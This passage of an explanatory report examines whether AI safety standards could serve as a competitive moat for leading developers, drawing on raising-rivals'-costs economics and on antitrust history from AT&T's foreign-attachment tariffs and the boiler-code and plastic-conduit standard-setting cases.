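# Safety standards and compliance requirements as a competitive moat for leading AI developers

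## How a safety standard can protect a leading company from competition

Safety standards set out what a product or its maker must do to prevent harm to people. Meeting them costs money, and people disagree about which artificial intelligence (AI) companies that cost protects from competition. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, repeated his charge that the developer Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X that the company tries to make proposals that slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* and sided mostly with Amodei.

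### The terms of the dispute

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a company's position. A company can lead a market without a moat if it keeps making the better product. Many moats rest on a barrier to entry, which is a cost or obstacle that burdens new competitors more than established firms. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a second developer that enters only if it would win the business customer and earn an operating profit greater than the cost of entering. If the established developer expects no entry, it charges the higher of two possible fees, so a barrier can raise what customers pay even if no rival tries to enter.

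Raising rivals' costs means profiting by raising competitors' costs more than one's own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the example of an industry-wide wage contract. The terms were the same for every firm, but the contract cost small firms more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on capital.

Foreclosure means denying rivals the customers, inputs or distribution they need to compete. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a classic case from the aluminium industry. In 1914, Alcoa allegedly made contracts that paid electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers, though it bought no power from those utilities itself.

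Lock-in occurs when switching to another supplier or standard takes more money or effort than it is worth to users. It matters for safety as well as price. In the model from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), customers who cannot easily leave an AI vendor can do little when they learn of problems with its product, so the vendor has less reason to fix them.

Sacks's own charge was regulatory capture, in which firms steer the public rules that govern them to their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require bribery, and that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. Capture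 and a moat can therefore occur separately, since a company may profit from a rule it never asked for or lobby for one that does it no good.

US courts judge many agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, an antitrust test that weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. Liebeler, a critic of the theory of raising rivals' costs, noted that private plaintiffs now usually lose unless they show an injury to competition in the market as a whole, not just to themselves. Because courts weigh harms against benefits, companies are also unsure in advance what they may do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a past acknowledgement by the US antitrust agencies that companies may avoid useful joint work merely because they perceive the law as hostile to it. It also cites a statement by Anthropic that clearer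 antitrust rules would help determine how AI labs can cooperate on safety standards.

### Four routes from a standard to a moat

A safety standard can protect a leading company most simply by imposing a cost that is the same for firms of every size. Suppose a standard requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on audits, documentation and security staff. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. If the smaller company would otherwise have made a $4 million profit, it would instead lose $1 million, and investors who foresaw the loss would not fund it. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that older theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not change the expense of serving one more customer, so it affects competition by making some firms close and keeping others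 from starting.

Rules that require a developer to prove its own compliance can protect leading companies from competition even when the rules' designers want the opposite. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of such rules and acknowledges that they may raise the cost of entry and reinforce concentration among well-resourced incumbents. It recommends that regulators weigh these effects against the gain in compliance.

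A standard can also copy the leader's own methods. Yandle, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, traces this back to Magna Carta in the 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Magna Carta required all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth, so only weavers elsewhere who made cloth of another width had to change. Dickinson expects the same in AI, because officials who lack technical knowledge must get it from the dominant companies. Those companies can present their internal practices as "best practices" that rivals with different designs or less money will struggle to follow. Dickinson is arguing from incentives, in an article that opposes most technology-specific law. Confirming the claim in a particular case would require comparing the text of the rule with what the leader was already doing.

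Control over certification, the formal decision that a product or firm meets a standard, can protect a leading company even when the written requirement is fair. Whoever issues the certificate can delay it, charge a high price for it, keep the criteria vague or demand to see a rival's trade secrets. Delay alone may be enough to stop a start-up with a year's funding. Sacks objected that under a public AI regulator, models would wait in long queues for approval.

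Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, argues against private gatekeepers in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* It was published two days before OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticizes. Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and it published no criteria by which a fourth could qualify. Gomez writes that there were still only three 25 years later. The example fits the argument only in part, because a government agency controlled entry and the protected firms were the raters, not the companies they rated. A closer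 precedent is the antitrust exemption that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical and that manufacturers therefore had to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

Finally, compliance can become a condition of access to customers or inputs, even without legislation. If banks buy only from certified AI vendors, or a cloud company rents its chips only to developers who accept its safety terms, a voluntary standard works like a mandatory licence. Something like this has begun with the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* describes the framework's profile for generative AI as the benchmark against which risk management "is graded in practice". An uncertified developer in such a market is cut off from customers or chips it needs, though it can, in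 principle, earn the certificate.

### When a costlier rule makes the leader richer

Salop and Scheffman worked out when a company benefits from a rule that raises its own costs. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small firms take that price as given and produce until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The dominant firm serves the demand the fringe leaves, called its residual demand. A rule that raises the fringe's costs makes the small firms supply less at every price, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm and lets it charge more. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost.

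Suppose a safety standard adds $0.50 to the leader's cost per unit and $3 to the cost of each rival, and the market price rises by $1. The leader takes in $1 more per unit and spends $0.50 more. On 10 million units a year, that is an extra $5 million of profit. The rivals lose $2 on each unit they still sell, and buyers pay a dollar more. Where the dollar comes from depends on how buyers and rivals respond to prices. For small changes, Salop and Scheffman's condition is:

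rivals' cost increase ÷ leader's cost increase > 1 + (demand elasticity ÷ rivals' supply elasticity) ÷ (1 − leader's market share)

An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. If the leader has half the market and both elasticities equal 1, the right-hand side is 3. The left-hand side is $3 ÷ $0.50, or 6, so the leader gains, and it would still gain if the standard cost it anything less than $1 per unit. The right-hand side grows as buyers become more willing to stop buying when the price rises. If demand is perfectly elastic, the leader gets no price rise. The strategy would therefore be useless to an AI developer whose customers could easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover.

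Raising rivals' costs, as a safety standard can, is a cheaper way to weaken them than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The leader doesn't need large cash reserves, and it profits immediately, even if its rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman give mandatory product standards as an example that may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

An exemption for small firms turns the leader's gain from a safety standard into a loss. If the standard binds only the leader, its rivals' costs don't rise, so they supply as much as before and the leader is no more able to raise its price.

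| Change per unit, at unchanged output | Standard binds everyone | Standard exempts the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's cost | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Rivals' cost | +$3.00 | $0 |
| Market price | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Leader's margin | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Rivals' margin | −$2.00 | $0 |

An exemption for small companies also removes their fixed cost, so the $20 million company pays nothing while the $10 billion company still pays its $5 million. This is the core of Amodei's defence. He points to exemptions for companies below a set level of revenue or training cost, which he puts at $500 million for SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. He also points to Anthropic's support for testing leading models more rigorously than models behind the frontier.

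Exempting small developers spares them the compliance cost, but it solves less of the problem than it seems to. A company that grows to $500 million in revenue and then starts paying the $5 million gives up 1% of its revenue, which it can probably afford but which is still twenty times the leader's share. The exemption also needs a legal definition of who qualifies, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market solutions, warns that incumbents can use their technical knowledge to shape legal categories so that the burden falls on others. A legal exemption also doesn't help a small developer whose customers insist on the certificate anyway. If the small developer's model is as dangerous as the leader's, the exemption helps competition but reduces safety.

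### Bootleggers, Baptists and the public

When Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he expected industry to fight costly rules, but found that company representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of them. He explained this by comparison with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied openly for those laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called this a "crude theory" of the demand for regulation and its supply, but it has lasted because it explains how a rule can serve private interests while most of its supporters are sincere.

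The R Street Institute applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. As evidence of the developers' motive, it cites strong competition. Quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Companies under that much pressure have good reason to want relief. But the same figures indicate that no company yet has much of a moat, and a motive to seek protection does not show that safety standards have provided it.

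The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains why a law attracts supporters, but leaves open whether the law does any good. The Baptists may have been right that drink was harmful, even though bootleggers profited from Sunday closing. A company's gain from a safety rule is likewise weak evidence against the rule, because the case for the rule rests on harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the underlying market failure. Developers have too little reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or that fall on third parties such as the victims of fabricated intimate images. A rule that corrects this may well also benefit the company best prepared to comply with it.

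A safety rule can even benefit every company it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two firms, one that builds a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use, and proves that safety minimums set slightly above what each would have chosen leave both better off than no regulation. When the required increase is small enough, the gain, which is proportional to the increase, outweighs the part of the effect that depends on its square. The result shows that a rule is not necessarily bad just because the companies under it profit. It does not show that such a rule would be harmless to competition, because the two firms are partners and the model includes no potential new competitor.

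Kahn illustrates the argument with restaurants. Big chains probably comply with food-safety law more easily than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the law. The example is persuasive about food safety, but it is weak evidence about whether regulation keeps new competitors out. A count of existing restaurants leaves out those that never opened, and opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a leading AI model.

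### Telling a moat from a safeguard

Whether a particular standard works as a moat, a safeguard or both depends on four questions:

1. Would rivals have entered without the standard?
2. Was the hazard real?
3. Was a less exclusionary rule available?
4. Did safety improve?

The effect on entry is the hardest to judge because it requires a comparison with the market that would have existed without the rules. Amodei holds that AI concentrates power for reasons that "have nothing to do with regulation", chiefly the computing power it needs. If he is right, repealing every safety rule would bring in few new competitors. The claim is convenient for Anthropic, but researchers can test it by comparing firms on either side of a legal threshold, or the same industry before and after a rule, as economists have done with European privacy law.

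Evidence that a hazard is real should come from accidents, independent tests or injuries to third parties, not from the company that profits from the standard. Even a real hazard does not justify every rule against it. Yandle describes petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for each plant would have achieved the same control at much lower cost. For AI, less exclusionary options might include published criteria, an independent certifier, or a requirement that specifies the result and lets the developer choose the method.

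A rule can address a real hazard, look sensible and still fail. Catalytic converters were meant to clean up car exhaust, but they needed unleaded petrol, which cost more. Drivers who wanted to save money used leaded petrol, which destroyed the converters, and by Yandle's account those cars polluted more than they would have with slight engine changes instead. The record for AI is still short. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well those measures work over the long term.

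## AT&T and the devices it barred from the telephone network

For decades the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) decided what its customers could attach to their telephone lines. It ran the long-distance network and provided local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones, and regulators accepted this monopoly. AT&T also had a monopoly over telephones and office switchboards. In *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, a federal appeals court opinion, Oakes (1983) explained that AT&T kept its equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by refusing to let customers connect anyone else's equipment and cutting off those who did.

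The ban appeared in AT&T's tariffs, the schedules of charges and conditions that telephone companies file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It covered "foreign attachments", meaning any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T justified it on grounds of safety and service. A badly made device could put a dangerous voltage on the line and injure a repair worker. It could also send too strong a signal, causing other customers to hear noise or strangers' conversations, or send false switching signals, causing wrong numbers and billing errors. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment that the ban protected from competition.

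### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and customers had used more than 125,000 of them. Telephone companies told sellers and users that the tariffs prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it.

The Hush-A-Phone's maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. At the hearings in 1950, according to History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued that anyone who took a call from a Hush-A-Phone user would hear distorted speech and so would not get the service they had paid for. AT&T also claimed that users would leave telephones off the hook more often because the device was clumsy, an objection the FCC called "largely conjectural". The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. It still ruled for AT&T in December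 1955, because a user who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy could sound up to 13 decibels quieter, or about a twentieth of the sound power.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the FCC's decision in November 1956. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America*, observed that AT&T had no objection to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled speech at least as much as the Hush-A-Phone did. Only the two people on the call noticed any difference. Customers therefore had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, Bazelon also criticized the procedure as inherently unfair. AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a rival could sell nothing until the FCC gave permission, and the FCC had taken more than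 four years after oral argument to decide.

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to permit any device that did not injure its workers, its facilities or its service to the public. AT&T wrote the new tariff itself and still barred devices that had a direct electrical connection to the line or linked it to another communications system.

The ban on linking systems applied to the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, began selling in 1959. The device let a telephone caller talk to someone on a two-way mobile radio. An operator at the radio's base station placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the Carterfone passed sound between the two systems without wiring them together. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, although the telephone companies warned customers that they could lose their service. He sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court referred the dispute over the tariff to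 the FCC.

Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for telephone companies, insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network. Temin writes that inconvenience to the device's own users would not count as damage. The FCC's hearing examiner found no material harm, but would have kept the general ban because other devices might be dangerous. But the commissioners' decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), held that AT&T's tariff had been unlawful from the start because it prohibited harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still bar equipment that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest.

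### The protective connecting arrangement

In January 1969, AT&T replaced its ban with a requirement that customers wire their own equipment to the network only through a protective connecting arrangement, a box that the telephone company supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. The FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) allowed the new tariffs to take effect but expressly withheld approval. Devices that passed sound to the network without being wired to it, as the Carterfone did, did not need the box.

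The tariffs also set numerical limits for equipment. For example, a device's average signal could not exceed 12 decibels below one milliwatt (about 0.06 milliwatts) when it reached the telephone company's switching office. AT&T had thus published much of what a technical standard would need, but it required rivals to use the box as well as meet the limits.

AT&T's own equipment didn't need a box. Litton, a company that sold business telephone systems and later sued AT&T, gave the example of two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T could connect it directly, while the hotel that had bought from the manufacturer had to use a box. This is an almost pure case of raising rivals' costs, since customers paid the charge only if they bought from someone other than AT&T.

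Oakes noted that the box cost about $6 a month when AT&T rented out a home telephone for about $1.25, so even a customer who got a competitor's telephone for free would have paid more than AT&T's rental price. Higdon (1992), a telephone user, recalled in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?* that a similar charge for answering machines was $100 for installation and $5.50 a month. The added cost was proportionally smaller for expensive equipment. Litton estimated that the requirement added 18% to 35% to its customers' costs for key systems, the push-button telephones that let a small office share several lines, and 8% to 20% for private branch exchanges (PBXs), the switchboards used by larger offices.

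Customers often had to wait for the device AT&T required. In New England, telephone companies allowed themselves an average of 24 days to fill a request, but they missed the due date on 76% of requests, by an average of ten days. In October 1972 an executive at AT&T's Ohio affiliate asked how the company could keep requiring a device it couldn't provide.

The box could also make a rival's system less dependable. Kaufman (1981), in *Northeastern Telephone Company v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, explained that the box needed an external power source, so customers with a competitor's switchboard lost outside telephone service in a power cut, while those with AT&T's kept it. A Bell engineer conceded at trial that the box could have run on the power already in the telephone line.

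An AT&T task force had rejected such a box in early 1968, calling it "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier." It recommended technical approval of all terminal equipment (the telephones, switchboards and other devices at the customer's end of the line). AT&T later told the court that it chose the box because it feared antitrust trouble if it certified competitors' products itself, and because it believed that even good equipment could do harm if someone installed or maintained it badly. The antitrust worry was reasonable, but an independent certifier would have removed it.

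The US Department of Justice asked the FCC to formally investigate the new tariffs' rule that only telephone companies could supply the dialling unit. The FCC refused in August 1969 in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), preferring informal technical conferences that it had announced eight months earlier but not yet held. Johnson dissented, arguing that a regulator that is slow to authorize an innovation lets the companies it regulates hold off competition until they have had time to adapt.

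### What the National Academy of Sciences found

The FCC arranged for outside experts to examine the engineering. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) came from a panel of 15 that included an AT&T executive, a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and people from Xerox, Univac and smaller companies. The panel concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis.

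*Transmission and Protection Considerations*, the National Academy of Sciences' chapter on hazards, explains how a faulty device could endanger telephone repair workers. They handled wires with bare hands, because the wires were too fine and too closely packed for rubber gloves, and they worked beside hundreds of other wires in use. A faulty device could put 110 volts from a wall socket onto one of those wires, and the protectors on telephone lines would usually not operate at that voltage.

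Signal strength was a danger because people sending computer data, unlike people talking on the telephone, had a reason to exceed the limit. A stronger signal meant fewer errors for them but more noise for everyone else. A signal near 2,600 hertz could also imitate the tone that controlled long-distance calls, which might produce a wrong bill or cut a call off.

The panel found that the network could be protected by either AT&T's box or a properly authorized programme of technical standards, with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance, or by both together. It saw no technical reason why either remedy would significantly restrict innovation, and it thought certification would give users more room to innovate. It left the choice to others because that choice depended on economic and social questions and on how the industry should be organized. The Academy's letter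 to the FCC does not rank the two remedies, but AT&T later presented the study as support for the box, arguing that a regulator, not a private company, should run any certification programme.

### Registration under Part 68

The FCC took five more years to adopt certification. In November 1975 it created a registration programme, now known as Part 68 of its rules, and found that AT&T's requirement was "unnecessarily restrictive" and unjustly discriminatory. Various customers had long connected competitors' equipment without the box, and nobody had demonstrated any harm. The first order left out key systems and PBXs. A second order, in 1976, admitted those with built-in protective circuitry, but court challenges lasted until October 1977. In April 1978, almost ten years after the Carterfone decision, the FCC dropped the circuitry requirement for properly registered and installed systems.

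Part 68 set limits on the hazards AT&T had described: dangerous voltages, excessive signal power, electrical imbalance that lets interference into the line, and false control signals. Manufacturers applied to the FCC for registration. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), the FCC gave public notice of an application and took comments before granting or denying it, and could later revoke a registration. Telephone companies had to let customers connect registered equipment, while unregistered equipment still needed the protective box.

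The FCC regulated sound quality only where it related to network harm. It left buyers to judge whether a telephone muffled their voices, the objection that had kept Hush-A-Phone in litigation for years. The ban on harm applied to all terminal equipment, whoever made it. AT&T no longer wrote the limits or decided which competitors had met them, so it lost the control over certification that can turn even a fair standard into a moat.

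The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) reduced the government's role further by handing the technical criteria to a private council and allowing suppliers to declare their own compliance. The FCC explained in 2002 that, under this method, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory does the testing. The FCC kept the ban on the four harms, its enforcement powers and the telephone companies' duty to connect compliant equipment. It relied on manufacturers' and telephone companies' shared interest in protecting the network. This is indirect evidence that registration had worked, since the FCC would hardly have given up approving equipment if devices were frequently damaging the network.

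Competitors had begun to enter well before registration. Kaufman mentions large companies such as Nippon Electronics and International Telephone & Telegraph, as well as Northeastern Telephone, which two Connecticut businessmen founded in 1972 with $1,000. Its revenue grew from $70,000 in its first year to more than $3 million in 1978. Litton, by its own figures, was making almost a quarter of all sales by AT&T's competitors within 18 months of deciding to enter, yet it withdrew in early 1974. The box was therefore a serious cost in the business market but not an absolute barrier. It was close to one for ordinary home telephones, where it cost nearly five times AT&T's rental charge.

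AT&T's Connecticut affiliate responded to the new competition by introducing a payment plan under which customers eventually finished paying for their equipment, and by raising its advertising budget from $100 in 1969 to $450,000 in 1978. Most of these changes came before the 1978 rules, so they are evidence of the effects of competition rather than any added effect of registration. They also don't show how far prices fell once customers could freely connect registered equipment.

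### One company responsible for the whole system

AT&T's best argument was that the company responsible for telephone service had to control everything that affected it. If a call fails and the telephone and the line come from different companies, each can blame the other. AT&T also predicted that independent manufacturers would resist network improvements that would make their products obsolete. AT&T's chairman, John deButts, said in 1973 that the network was "too valuable a resource to risk" by dividing responsibility for it. His allies included the national association of state utility regulators.

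In the Carterfone decision, Johnson had already answered the point about obsolescence. AT&T could improve the network whenever it liked and publish revised standards, and owners would have to adapt their older devices or stop using them.

AT&T's evidence on divided responsibility was weaker than the company implied. In 1973 it told the FCC that studies of ordinary lines were finding at least 25% more trouble reports where customers had supplied their own equipment. Oakes noted that such figures measured effects on the network, not their causes. AT&T generally required competitors' equipment on those lines to use its box, which by Litton's account sometimes malfunctioned. If the competitors' equipment did cause the trouble, the box was failing to prevent it.

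Private data lines provided better evidence. AT&T found that 8.5% of customers with their own transmitters on these lines used too much power and degraded other people's service, as the Academy's panel had expected data users to do. This shows that written limits were not enough and supports testing equipment before connection, but it does not establish that AT&T had to supply the protection.

AT&T never proved, either to the FCC or at the Litton trial, that a competitor's equipment had harmed the network. In an internal report, apparently from 1971, it admitted that "a credibility gap exists". The protective box might explain some of the good record, but it cannot explain the lack of proven harm from equipment that customers had connected without it.

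The Litton jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. AT&T argued that Litton would have failed anyway because of its other problems, which included the indictment of four executives for bribery. But the appeals court upheld the verdict, and Conner (1985), the trial judge, recorded the judgment as $276,774,729 after the automatic tripling of antitrust damages. Northeastern did much worse in its own suit. The same appeals court rejected its complaints about the Bell companies' low prices, advertising and new products, and ordered a new trial only on whether AT&T had deliberately designed the box to impede competitors.

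## Rivals excluded by private safety codes for boilers and electrical conduit

AT&T wrote its own rules for what customers could connect to the telephone network. In many other American industries, the members of private standard-setting organisations agree on technical or safety standards. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp counts some 600 of these organisations in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), an essay on whether such bodies could set rules for AI. Many members work for companies that compete in the market the standard covers. The organisations cannot make law, but states and cities copy their codes into law, and insurers and inspectors follow them. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, a market's leading manufacturer used such a code against a rival with a new kind of product.

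### The boiler cutoff with a time delay

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel before the water gets dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades, and one of its executives put its share at more than 70%. Its cutoff used a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, which entered the market in the mid-1960s, instead fixed a probe in the side of the boiler. Surging and bubbling could make the water drop briefly below the probe while the overall level was still safe, so Hydrolevel added a time delay to prevent needless shutoffs. In early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, which had been a McDonnell & Miller customer for several years.

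Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's section on fuel cutoffs. According to Blackmun's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped draft the question so that the answer would be no.

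ASME's staff secretary followed routine and passed the letter to Hardin. Hardin treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level. The secretary signed the answer without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery. But the code required only that the fuel stop when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the boiler's gauge glass, and a cutoff with a delay could do that if the installer mounted it high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

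Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later, from a former customer, and demanded a correction. In June 1972, ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained wary. In 1974, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's troubles, an ASME committee investigated, missed James's part in drafting the question, and praised him for being forthright. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it kept only the lawsuit and sold its other assets for salvage value.

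McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. An appeals court found the $7.5 million judgment excessive and sent it back for recalculation, but agreed that ASME was liable.

ASME argued that it should not pay for a scheme it had neither approved nor intended to benefit from. The Supreme Court held it liable under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes an organisation answerable for an agent's wrongdoing if its own conduct led outsiders to believe that the agent was speaking for it. Hardin's answer hurt Hydrolevel because it carried ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety, whereas customers could have dismissed the same statement from McDonnell & Miller as a competitor's sales talk.

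Blackmun also argued that if ASME were liable only for acts it had ratified, it would do best to know as little as possible about its committees, and that only ASME could change the procedures for all its committees. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the jury had already found either that ASME ratified its agents' conduct or that the agents acted in its interests.

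In dissent, Powell noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to a crippling judgment. He feared ASME would stop answering. Instead, it began publishing its written technical inquiries and interpretations, and closer review turned up a few that needed correction. That supports Blackmun's view that ASME could fix the problem, but it doesn't resolve Powell's other worry, that a small non-profit might not survive triple damages.

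### The vote on plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through the walls and floors of a building. In 1980 almost all conduit on the American market was steel. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made conduit from polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic, and wanted the National Electrical Code to permit plastic conduit. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members, revises that code every three years. By 1982, 26 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and another 19 had adopted it with amendments. Testing laboratories normally would not list a product that fell outside the code, and many contractors would not use one.

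Carlon claimed that its conduit was more pliable than steel, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. Opponents objected that PVC might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes. Both sides accepted that this concern had a scientific basis. NFPA sent the proposal to an expert panel on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. According to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the panel first rejected the proposal but approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations by Carlon.

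The proposal then went to the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where a simple majority of those present could send it back to the panel. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone brought 155, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and expenses, and its leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The motion to send the proposal back passed by 394 votes to 390 and would have failed without the recruits.

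The man running Carlon's campaign had also misread the rules, believing until about a month before the meeting that members could not send a proposal back from the floor. By the time he learned otherwise, it was too late to sign up new voters, but Carlon sought support from other plastics companies and fire marshals. Carlon appealed to NFPA's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

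Carlon's lawsuit went better. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but that it had subverted the code-making process and could have expressed its opposition in less restrictive ways. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which was tripled to $11.4 million. The award covered only the harm that exclusion from the code caused in the market on its own. Carlon received nothing for the harm from governments writing the code into law, although Allied itself said that this caused most of the anticompetitive effect.

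That harm was left out because US antitrust law lets competitors lobby the government together, even if they hope to destroy a rival. Lawyers call this Noerr immunity, after a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers. Allied argued that it had the same immunity because so many states adopted the electrical code almost automatically. The Second Circuit rejected the argument, citing its own ruling against AT&T in the Litton case. AT&T had decided in its boardroom to require the protective box, and filing the tariff with the FCC did not turn that decision into a request for government action.

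The Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two, though Brennan called the case "close to the line". Unlike legislators, NFPA's members don't answer to the public, and many have money at stake. Allied could still lobby any state and argue within NFPA from accurate scientific evidence, but it could not fill the deciding body with people who shared its financial interest.

White, dissenting, argued that the people who understand a product best are mostly those who design, make or sell it. He warned that companies might hesitate to report a real hazard in a rival's product if winning the argument could bring a suit for triple damages. Brennan replied that the ruling covered people who exercise decision-making authority, not those who merely try to persuade. That distinction helps an outside witness more than a company engineer on a code panel, who both argues and votes.

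The Second Circuit also held that objective evidence against plastic conduit was no defence, just as a reasonable price is no defence to price-fixing. The comparison is strained, because buyers don't need competitors to fix prices for them but may need someone to keep a dangerous material out of their walls. The Supreme Court ruled only on Noerr immunity, not on this point.

The NFPA approved PVC conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in its 1987 code. The 1984 rule addressed the fear of high-rise fires and let plastic compete elsewhere, so the hazard could be handled without excluding plastic from every building. Hovenkamp writes in The Monopoly Problem that the use of plastic conduit then grew rapidly and is now widespread, so the earlier exclusion had probably held back entry. The court opinions contain no evidence on whether the exclusion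 also prevented injuries.

### What an excluded company must prove

Hovenkamp traces the Supreme Court's acceptance of standard setting by competitors to Maple Flooring, a 1925 case about an association of flooring manufacturers. The case is a weak precedent for safety codes because the government conceded that standardizing the product was beneficial, and no excluded rival was before the Court. The government objected instead to the exchange of figures on costs, freight rates and sales.

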